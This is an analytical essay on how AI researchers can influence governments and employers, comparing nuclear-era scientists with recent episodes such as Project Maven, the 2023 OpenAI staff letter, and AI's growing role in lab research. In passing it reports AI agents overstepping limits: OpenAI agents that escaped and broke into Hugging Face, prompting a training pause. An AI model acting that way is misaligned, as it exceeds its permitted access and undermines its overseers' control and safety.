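Among the five cases, the slowest decisions were those that needed several governments to agree, though five cases can't establish a rule and their starting points differ. If slowing AI safely requires a deal with China, as some people think, that deal could be slow too.

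Political deadlock also took up much of the 57 months. The three governments stopped testing within days of the start of the talks, and the pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The final negotiations, in Moscow in July 1963, took less than two weeks. Governments can therefore agree on a temporary halt long before they have a treaty, and can finish a treaty quickly once their leaders want one.

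### How far forecasters misjudged the pace

Experts mostly did not foresee the recent progress in AI. If they had, governments could have started earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen.

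The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and in November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, as Faisal notes. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

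In August 2025 he also forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He says he made errors like this because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also didn't fully appreciate that on such tests a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

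Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so his conclusion supports his earlier argument. A different set of forecasts looks much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The median FrontierMath forecast was higher than the score Todd predicted for a year later, so "almost everyone" in his title is too strong.

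Forecasters were also right about some of the slower effects of AI. Todd notes that most of them expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, a little above the 4% most forecasters had expected. An official who plans around the median expert date for a new capability will probably be late, but could easily act too early on a prediction of mass unemployment.

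### How speed weakens scientific advice

Suppose Marta, the hypothetical researcher who resigned from an AI company, had left in March 2026 and told a government committee that AI agents couldn't learn an unfamiliar game without instructions. Her claim would have been correct then but wrong by 3 September. If her new job required a top-secret clearance, which can take most of a year, this part of her knowledge could have been out of date before she started.

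Written reviews also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that tests designed to stay hard for years become too easy for models within months. In its 2026 survey, Claude Opus 4.6 led the March rankings, and agents still failed roughly one in three attempts on structured tests. An official who read the survey that November would have read about models that Anthropic and its competitors had already replaced.

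Rules take longer to write than reviews, so they can miss kinds of systems that appear in the meantime. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and organized it mainly around specific uses, such as screening job applicants. Legislators were still negotiating the act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules, like SB 53, rely partly on thresholds for the computing power used in training. Such thresholds will become less useful if smaller models become able to do what only the largest can do now.

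Nuclear expertise also went out of date. Manhattan Project engineers tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges but gave up after running into practical problems. After the war, small American and Soviet teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and Ord puts their efficiency at about 50 times that of the other methods. An adviser who had left the project in 1944 might have kept telling officials that centrifuges were impractical. Inspection rules written only for the enormous plants of the 1940s would have missed the much smaller ones that later became possible.

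But some of what Marta knows would last longer. She knows who at her old company can delay a release and which safety tests staff are tempted to cut when a deadline is close. This knowledge may stay accurate for years, unless the company reorganizes. She also knows to ask which setup produced a benchmark score. That question was still useful in November 2026, though every score had changed since July.

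Legislators can also plan for rules to become outdated. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. This helps only if the department has staff who can tell when a definition no longer works and the legislature acts on their recommendations.

### When the government was the faster side

Nuclear scientists sometimes had little time to advise the government. The United States bombed Hiroshima 21 days after the first nuclear test, so scientists who hoped to influence how it used the bomb had to act before anyone had seen one explode.

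Contrary to the usual picture, policy moved faster than technology on the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers and decided to pursue the weapon on 31 January 1950. Nobody had a workable design until 1951, and the first full-scale test took place in November 1952, almost three years after his decision. Because he decided so early, opponents had only the three months after the advisers' report to persuade him.

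The advisers could answer in time because their committee had existed since 1947 and its members already had clearances. Eisenhower, too, could meet his scientists eleven days after the Sputnik launch because their panel already existed. These committees had taken months or years to set up, but they could respond within weeks.

A few organizations already employ people who know how to evaluate AI models. METR, one of them, could hardly have reported on OpenAI's escaped agents within two months if it had first needed to hire such people. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 are enough only if officials have already written the tests and hired people to run them.

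### When to move into policy, and for how long

A researcher who waits for a crisis before applying to the government will probably miss the important decisions, because getting hired, obtaining a clearance and selling shares could together take longer than Truman took to decide on the hydrogen bomb. Moving early into an office that will later have to act quickly therefore makes sense, even though some of the researcher's knowledge will go out of date there. It also makes sense to be wary of waiting another quarter for more shares to vest, because three months is more than a third of the time that AI took to master ARC-AGI-3.

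How long to stay in government depends on the job. A researcher hired to explain what current models can do should assume that this knowledge will last about a year, a guess based on the dates above. After that, the researcher needs to return to technical work or have a post that includes testing new models before release. Someone setting up a testing office or drafting a law should plan to stay for several years, because it takes time to learn how an agency works and earn its staff's trust, and that knowledge stays useful when new models come out.

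After the war, Hans Bethe returned to his professorship at Cornell but kept consulting for Los Alamos, so his technical knowledge was current when he advised presidents. An official who regulates AI companies usually can't also consult for one. For that official, the nearest equivalent is a government laboratory with early access to the companies' models.

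## Influence through advice and through the power to leave

Researchers who want to change what an organization does can try to change an official's or executive's mind through advice. They can also refuse a task or threaten to leave. Advice works only if the listener is willing and able to act on it. A threat to leave can work even on an executive who still disagrees, if replacing the staff would be worse for the organization than giving in.

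People who urge scientists to enter politics usually want them to advise the government. Axios' *AI makers get political* reports that Ed Felten, a Princeton professor who had advised President Obama, told AI researchers at a 2018 conference in Montreal to fight to be in the room with political decision-makers. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) takes the Manhattan Project as proof that scientists have considerable influence. But of three major attempts by scientists to advise the American government between 1945 and 1949, only one succeeded. It was a campaign aimed at Congress and the public, and many of the best-connected physicists did not support it at first.

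### The petitions of 1945

By June 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had developed the reactors that made plutonium, had finished most of its war work, and its scientists had time to think about how the government would use the bomb. James Franck, a German refugee, had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to someone senior before the bomb was used. He chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard and Seaborg, that argued against a surprise attack on Japan.

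The committee's Franck Report predicted that other countries would have bombs within years, however well the United States kept its secrets. The committee thought that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for such an agreement. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

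Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, attached a note telling Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save. Historians aren't sure that Stimson ever read the report. His advisory committee had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's own panel of physicists (Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence) replied on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

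Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His petition of 17 July asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to consider the moral responsibility involved. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed it. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller decided not to circulate an earlier version after talking to Oppenheimer. The petition went through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August, a week after the order to bomb went out, and Truman apparently never saw it.

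The physicists the government listened to in 1945 were the ones who agreed with its plans. The Chicago scientists had to send their advice through people who disagreed with it and could delay it. They were also divided. When Compton had 150 of them polled in July, 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. The rest preferred a harmless demonstration or no use at all.

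The Chicago scientists would have had little leverage by refusing to work, because the project no longer depended on them. If 70 scientists at Los Alamos had threatened to stop work that June, Groves would have had a much bigger problem. Still, the country was at war, some of the younger staff were soldiers, and the public would have had little sympathy.

### The campaign for civilian control

In October 1945 Congress took up a bill, drafted in the War Department, to put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which military officers could serve. The bill set long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. The House committee in charge held one day of hearings and meant to move quickly. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill.

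Many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos did not. They formed local associations, joined them into a national federation and opened a small office in Washington. Over the winter they visited members of Congress, gave public talks and explained nuclear physics to journalists. The House committee had to reopen its hearings, and the bill stalled.

In December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission, which Truman endorsed. The following March a Senate committee voted to give the military a strong say in the commission's work, and the scientists' allies in churches, unions and women's groups helped organize a flood of angry letters. The senators settled for a military liaison committee that could object to decisions but not veto them. Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946.

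The scientists had help. Truman's budget officials also disliked the War Department's bill, because a part-time commission would have been largely outside the president's control, and government lawyers drafted much of McMahon's alternative. But in early October those officials had no rival bill ready, and without the protests the House might well have passed the War Department's bill before they had one. This is probably the strongest example of influence by atomic-era scientists.

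The scientists did not get everything they wanted. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the senators rewrote the section on information, and the act that established civilian control also created the secrecy rules for Restricted Data.

Many scientists left the weapons laboratories to return to universities. When David Lilienthal became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, he found hardly any bombs ready for use, partly because people trained to assemble them had gone. The departures slowed weapons work but gave the scientists no say over policy, because nobody had used leaving to press a demand.

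### The hydrogen bomb

Scientists had much better access in October 1949, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee whether to answer the first Soviet test with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended advised against it. Nobody knew how to make the weapon work, and trying would use up reactor capacity needed to make plutonium. They also objected that a bomb with no upper limit on its power would be a means of killing enormous numbers of civilians.

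Six of the eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee who met in October 1949 wanted the United States never to build the hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon evil "in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to build it. Three of the Commission's five commissioners also opposed a crash programme.

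Teller and Lawrence argued the other way, as did the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Senator McMahon, the champion of civilian control. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to review the question. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and ended the meeting after about seven minutes. The scientists had advised him on whether the weapon would make the country safer, but he seems to have been more concerned about what would happen if only the Soviet Union had one. The advisers' technical doubts did little to address that concern.

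Most of the hydrogen bomb's opponents kept working. Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, considered leaving the advisory committee but stayed after the secretary of state asked them not to resign. Fermi did calculations for the bomb at Los Alamos that summer. Bethe turned down an invitation from Teller and joined eleven other physicists in calling for a promise never to use the weapon first. He too worked on the bomb after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951.

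A collective refusal would probably have slowed the hydrogen bomb project but not stopped it, though nobody can be sure because the opponents never tried one. Teller had trouble recruiting, but the main obstacle in 1950 was that his design didn't work. Once he and Ulam had a better one, the government could probably have found enough physicists who supported the weapon to build it.

### Belfield's two explanations of AI activism

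AI researchers have tried withholding labour more often. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) studied campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and asked why some had worked. It opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet" because they are in short supply.

One of his two frameworks treats the researchers as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share recognized knowledge, beliefs about what causes what, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Scholars have used the term for the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Belfield takes from earlier research five conditions that help such a group persuade:

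- The issue matters to the public and is uncertain.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
- Good data exist, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions.
- The experts get involved early, or while officials still treat the question as technical.
- They are credible and more united than their opponents.

The nuclear cases fit this list fairly well. The campaign for civilian control began before Congress had settled on a policy, and legislators badly needed someone to explain the subject. The Franck Report came after Stimson's committee had made its recommendation. The 1949 advisory committee had excellent access and was almost united, but physicists outside it were divided.

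Belfield's other framework is bargaining. Each side's power depends on how much it can harm the other if there is no deal, and on how well it can withstand the harm to itself. He again lists five conditions, most of which he thought favoured AI researchers in 2020. The last column of the table shows how they look now.

| Condition for strong bargaining | In 2020, according to Belfield | In late 2026 |
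|---|---|---|
| The product needs constant upkeep, and the company depends on public goodwill | Favourable | Mixed, since businesses and governments are also large customers |
| Law and contracts protect workers who act together | Unfavourable: few unions, many confidentiality agreements | Still mostly unfavourable, though California protects some safety reports |
| The work needs highly skilled people | Favourable | Still favourable, but AI does more of the work |
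| Replacements are scarce | Favourable, though more graduates were coming | Very favourable for the top researchers |
| Staff are willing to act together | Favourable | Favourable on safety, weaker on military work |

Belfield's cases vary in how strongly they demonstrate researchers' influence. By 2020, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. Countries were discussing a ban at the United Nations but had not agreed on one. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre it ran with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The boycott had succeeded, but KAIST may have given up little if it had never planned to build them.

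He also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This suggests that threats to leave are believable, though people who answer such surveys may care about the issue more than their colleagues do.

In an appendix, Belfield describes employees as a possible veto player, a group whose agreement is needed for any change. On this view, the US government, company managers and AI staff would all have to agree before the companies worked widely on autonomous weapons. Staff who are hard to replace do have this veto over their own company, but they don't have it over the government if another company will take the contract, as happened in his best-known case.

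### Project Maven and Google's later policy

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. In March 2018 Google's staff learned that their company was working on it, and in April about 3,000 of them signed a protest letter. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

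Google's staff very probably caused its decision on Maven. Managers had signed the contract, defended it and hoped for more similar work, and no important customer was asking them to stop. The staff's influence on the JEDI decision is less clear. Google said that the contract might conflict with its new principles, but also that the company lacked some of the required government certifications.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2019 it chose Microsoft for JEDI, although employees at Microsoft and Amazon had also petitioned against military or police contracts. Google returned to large military contracts in 2022, when it won a share of JEDI's successor. In February 2025 Google removed the promise not to build AI for weapons, which had been in its principles for a little under seven years.

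Two anonymous Google employees had expected this kind of trouble. While protesting against a censored search engine for China in 2018, they wrote that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that resistance to military work seems to have weakened since then.

In early 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Within days of that refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement kept similar limits. The letter may have helped preserve those limits, but it did not stop the deal. It had about a third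 as many signatures from two companies as the Maven letter had from Google alone.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff made a much more powerful threat in 2023. On Friday 17 November the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

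Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft's offer of jobs meant that nobody had to fear unemployment. The board could meet their main demand in a day. If it refused, it would be left running a company with almost no staff. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter wasn't the only cause of his return, but it is hard to see how the board could have held out against it.

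The employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Signing a letter that demanded a slower release schedule would instead put part of their wealth at risk, so far fewer of them would probably sign.

This case should trouble supporters of worker power in AI, because staff may use their bargaining power for ends that outsiders don't share. The directors whom the staff forced out had a legal duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. The staff's letter weakened the board, which could have overruled the chief executive on safety. The letter wasn't a vote against safety, though, since the directors never said they had dismissed Altman over it.

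### "Pacing the Frontier" and OpenAI's lobbying

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' appeal for government help with slowing AI research, came out on 28 July 2026 and contained no threat. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the appeal was not a confrontation between workers and their managers.

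OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. Its statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepted that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI development. Staff may have encouraged this, but OpenAI had another reason, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which it had disclosed a week before the letter. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development.

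The letter's main effect may have been on what the companies knew about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. An executive who privately favours slowing down can do little if he thinks his competitors would never agree. He has more reason to raise the subject after seeing their senior scientists sign the same statement. But the government didn't have to do anything in response, and none of the four layers of checks in September's White House accord is a tool for slowing AI research.

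Staff may have had more effect on how OpenAI lobbies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation.

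An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that internal debate was good but that the pace of the company's technological progress ultimately drove its policy positions. Curi's other sources said executives were adapting to a public backlash and safety incidents. Once a company expects some regulation, it has a commercial reason to support the bills it finds acceptable.

The cancelled donation is the most likely example of staff influence, because Brockman had planned to make it and researchers had objected to that particular group. But the backlash could also have changed his mind. The case is weaker for the state bills, since an executive who cared only about profit might also have supported them. Comparing OpenAI with other companies would help settle this. If companies with quieter researchers changed their lobbying just as much in the same months, OpenAI's staff probably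 made little difference.

Researchers' influence over their employer can also reduce the employer's influence in Washington. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. OpenAI's tolerance also has limits. The day before Curi's article appeared, news broke that the company had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

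### When AI does the research

Belfield worried that a growing supply of graduates would make AI researchers easier to replace. By 2026, the researchers also had to consider that AI might replace them.

Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Anthropic's filing to go public put the share above 90% for September. Researchers also have to decide what to try next, so Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

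In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

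By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Over 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude graded its own role, so the exact figure may be inaccurate, but the increase is large enough that moderate grading errors wouldn't change the direction.

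This doesn't mean that Anthropic's researchers lost 26% of their bargaining power. It depends on whether the colleagues who stay can supervise the AI agents of those who leave. Take a team of ten people who each do one unit of work, and suppose that half of them walk out:

- Without AI, output falls from 10 units to 5.
- If each person also directs agents that do two more units, the team produces 30. If nobody can take over the leavers' agents, output falls to 15, so the company still loses half of its output and three times as many units as before.
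- If the five who stay can direct all the agents, output falls only to 25, which is a loss of one sixth.

AI can therefore make each researcher more valuable for a while and then make most of them easier to do without. The few who choose the research direction may keep their power longest. A company also keeps its chips, models and AI agents when staff leave.

The companies' evidence on how far this has gone is mixed. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how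 METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. AI's effect may have changed within weeks, or he may have meant benefits that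 the October measurements missed. If the 88% figure still holds, DeepMind would struggle to function without its engineers.

Researchers who expect their bargaining power to shrink have a reason to use it soon, and to ask for things that will outlast it. Google's managers could withdraw its promise on weapons whenever they chose, but a law, or a contract that gives outside evaluators a right of access, is harder to undo. The civilian agency that scientists campaigned for in 1946 has changed its name and structure, but civilians still run the American weapons laboratories.

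### Which lessons about access survive

The lesson of the 1949 disappointment applies almost unchanged to AI. Advisers with access get a hearing, but the person they advise may be worried about something else. Truman was worried about the Soviet Union, and a president or chief executive today may be just as worried about China or a competitor. Good access is still worth having, but a researcher who takes an advisory post should expect to lose arguments even when the other advisers agree.

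Officials can still choose their experts. Stimson could set aside the Chicago scientists because Oppenheimer's panel gave him a different answer, and Truman had Teller and Lawrence to support the hydrogen bomb when other scientists opposed it. AI researchers disagree with one another at least as much, so an official who dislikes one researcher's warning can easily find another who will play it down. Agreement among researchers who usually disagree may therefore be more persuasive than another meeting with a minister.

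The success of 1946 would be harder to repeat with AI. Atomic energy was new to Congress, which had no settled policy and needed physicists to explain the subject. The scientists had enormous prestige after Hiroshima and no financial stake in the outcome. Legislators still need technical help with AI, but they now also hear from well-funded company lobbyists, and a researcher who owns company stock looks less disinterested. A similar campaign is most likely to work on a narrow technical bill that neither party has yet adopted as its own.

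The hope of finding one listener who can settle the matter does not carry over to AI, because nobody has a monopoly on it. Nuclear history also has little to teach about bargaining, since the physicists hardly tried it. But AI researchers can combine advice with bargaining. They can use their value to an employer to stop it from opposing a law, and legislators can then apply that law to its competitors as well. If OpenAI's employees are right about their part in its support for the California audit bill, they have already used their value to the company in this way.

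## How insiders come to serve what they set out to restrain

Researchers who want to use their value to an employer to influence it have to stay employed, often for years, and in that time the employer may change them more than they change it. People who warn AI researchers about this often cite the scientists who advised the American government on nuclear weapons. Those scientists hoped to restrain the arms race but, by some accounts, contributed to it.

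### What counts as co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its best-known definition in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the federal agency that built dams in the Tennessee Valley. An organization co-opts people when it absorbs them into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". The agency won over powerful farming interests by giving them a part in its work. They stopped opposing it, but they also changed its farm programme to suit their own purposes, which shows that absorbed critics can sometimes change the institution. People who warn scientists about co-optation mean the opposite result, in which the critics' work comes to serve the institution's aims.

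Other things can look the same from outside. Suppose that Marta, the hypothetical researcher, joined her AI company to stop it from releasing models it couldn't control, and that two years later she was approving every release. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Persuasion: she studied the test results and concluded that the models were safer than she had feared. An outsider with the same evidence would probably agree.
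- Compromise: she still thinks the releases come too early, but she accepted them in return for something specific, such as a larger testing budget.
- Self-interest: she knows the releases are dangerous and approves them because of her shares.
- Co-optation: she sincerely believes she is restraining the company, but her work now mostly helps it release models.

Co-optation is the hardest of these to detect because it involves no bad faith, and Marta would sincerely deny it. One check is to ask what she would have said about the same release before she joined, and whether anything besides her job has changed since.

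Several pressures can lead insiders to serve an institution they set out to restrain. Money gives them a stake in its success. An adviser who fears losing access saves her objections for a more important occasion, which may never come. A shared vocabulary makes some options easy to discuss and others sound naive. And someone who believes that her replacement would be worse has a reason to stay whatever the institution does.

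### Benjamin Wilson's case against the arms controllers

In *Strange Stability* (2025), Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that the founders of American arms control ended up serving the weapons industry. Their field developed in the 1950s and 1960s around the idea of strategic stability, a situation in which neither of two nuclear powers would strike first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. They can achieve this by putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that enough survive an attack to strike back. In the familiar story, independent scientists discovered this principle and used it to restrain generals and weapons makers.

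In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson disputes both parts of that story. He says American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before anyone talked about stability, and later used the idea flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He also says the scientists were not independent, because they represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, and always argued for more research and development to make better weapons.

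Some of these ties came from consulting. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability*, the group that advised the government and warned the public also developed weapons for private companies. Wilson's earlier article *The Consultants* (2015) describes the physicists who created nonlinear optics, the study of how intense laser light behaves in matter. They moved between university posts, defence companies and government panels, and took research problems with them. A physicist whose colleagues all had clients had little reason to see his own as a conflict of interest. This is good evidence that consulting was ordinary and shaped research, but it doesn't establish that consulting changed anyone's advice about weapons. To show that, Wilson would need evidence that similar advisers without clients gave different advice.

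Wilson's book calls the policy these advisers supported the "doctrine of development without deployment", a phrase that Matias (2026) quotes in an essay also called *Strange Stability*. Under this doctrine, the government pays for research on a weapon but does not put it into service. For example, Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both declined to deploy Nike Zeus, an Army missile defence system, and their science advisers supported the refusal while also supporting more research. The advisers did act as a restraint, since the country avoided buying a system that an attacker could probably have defeated, but the contractors still got years of development work.

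The alternative was disarmament, which would have ended weapons development as well. Wilson says the arms controllers put great energy into arguing against it. They said nobody could verify it and the first country to rearm would gain a large advantage. He points out that this position was very convenient for the research organizations they represented.

Verification was a real problem, even if it was also a convenient argument for American advisers, because the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for decades. We would learn more from how hard the advisers tried to solve it. They worked hard on verifying limits on nuclear testing, and the government paid for a large programme of research into detecting underground explosions. If they put much less effort into verifying the destruction of weapons, that would support Wilson.

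Alex Wellerstein, the historian who doubts Szilard's influence, endorsed Wilson's book and described its argument as being about co-optation. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Wilson says the scientists served forces they claimed to oppose, "sometimes without realizing they were doing it", so he isn't accusing all of them of hypocrisy.

### Bethe and Garwin's article against missile defence

In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a limited missile defence aimed mainly at a possible Chinese attack. The following March, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could get past such a system with decoys or by blinding its radars with nuclear explosions. They also feared Sentinel would push the Soviet Union to build more missiles. Opponents of Sentinel used the article, and Bethe and Garwin became models of the independent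 scientist who tells the public what the government won't.

Wilson tells a less flattering story. By Matias's account, Bethe and Garwin first submitted a draft that supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors used "assertive hand-holding" to turn it into an article against the weapon. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. The scientist-activists who later took them as an example didn't know this.

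Commentators disagree about how far this discredits the two physicists, Bethe and Garwin. A critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) objects to Wilson's suggestion that they "seem to have calculated" their choice. The critic finds no evidence of calculation in what Wilson cites, and thinks Wilson should have made it clear if he was only inferring it. Wilson's wider charge that the two men were two-faced depends partly on this inference.

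The editors may also have asked good questions that persuaded the authors to change their minds between drafts. Their later work makes this more likely. They went on opposing missile defence for decades, and in 1984 they wrote another *Scientific American* article, with two colleagues, against President Reagan's plan for defences in space. If they had only been pretending to oppose missile defence, they would have had little reason to keep it up for so long.

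Their business ties don't explain the article very well either. Bethe had consulted for Avco, which made the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, and Avco did not obviously profit when Americans turned against missile defence. The ties are better evidence that neither man was likely to question weapons research as such. Readers in 1968 should still have been told about them.

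### The test ban and the missile defence treaty

Defenders of the science advisers can point to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, after which radioactive fallout declined steeply. Eisenhower's advisers had supported a ban on all tests, which the leaders of the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed. Advisers who simply served the weapons makers would have sided with the laboratories.

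Several scientists who had advised presidents testified to Congress against missile defence in 1969, and that August the Senate approved the successor to the Sentinel missile defence system only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, and later to one. The treaty lasted 30 years and gave each side less reason to build extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

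Both treaties also fit Wilson's description of development without deployment. Kennedy won the military's support for the test ban by promising strong laboratories and an active programme of underground tests, which remained legal. The United States carried out well over half of its nuclear tests after signing it. The 1972 treaty restricted what each side could deploy but let a good deal of research continue.

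The advisers seem to have compromised on the test ban. They wanted a complete ban and knowingly accepted less, but what they got was valuable. Co-optation better describes their attitude to weapons research, if Wilson is right that they always wanted more of it. Even so, their dismissal of disarmament can only have done much harm if disarmament was achievable, and Soviet resistance to inspection probably did more to prevent it than their advice did.

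### The same pressures inside AI companies

Wilson suspects that some of the most influential promoters of military research now come from Silicon Valley, though he declines to tell today's scientists how to behave. The pressures he describes apply most directly to safety researchers, who often join AI companies to make the technology less dangerous.

These researchers are likely to own shares in the company whose products they check, which gives them a larger financial stake than Bethe had as a paid consultant. But outsiders know that Anthropic's staff own Anthropic stock, whereas few of Bethe's readers knew about his clients. People can also benefit financially from raising alarm, and Matias wonders whether some well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse want the job security that the arms race gave physicists. He admits that his own call for independent evaluators is also a financial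 argument.

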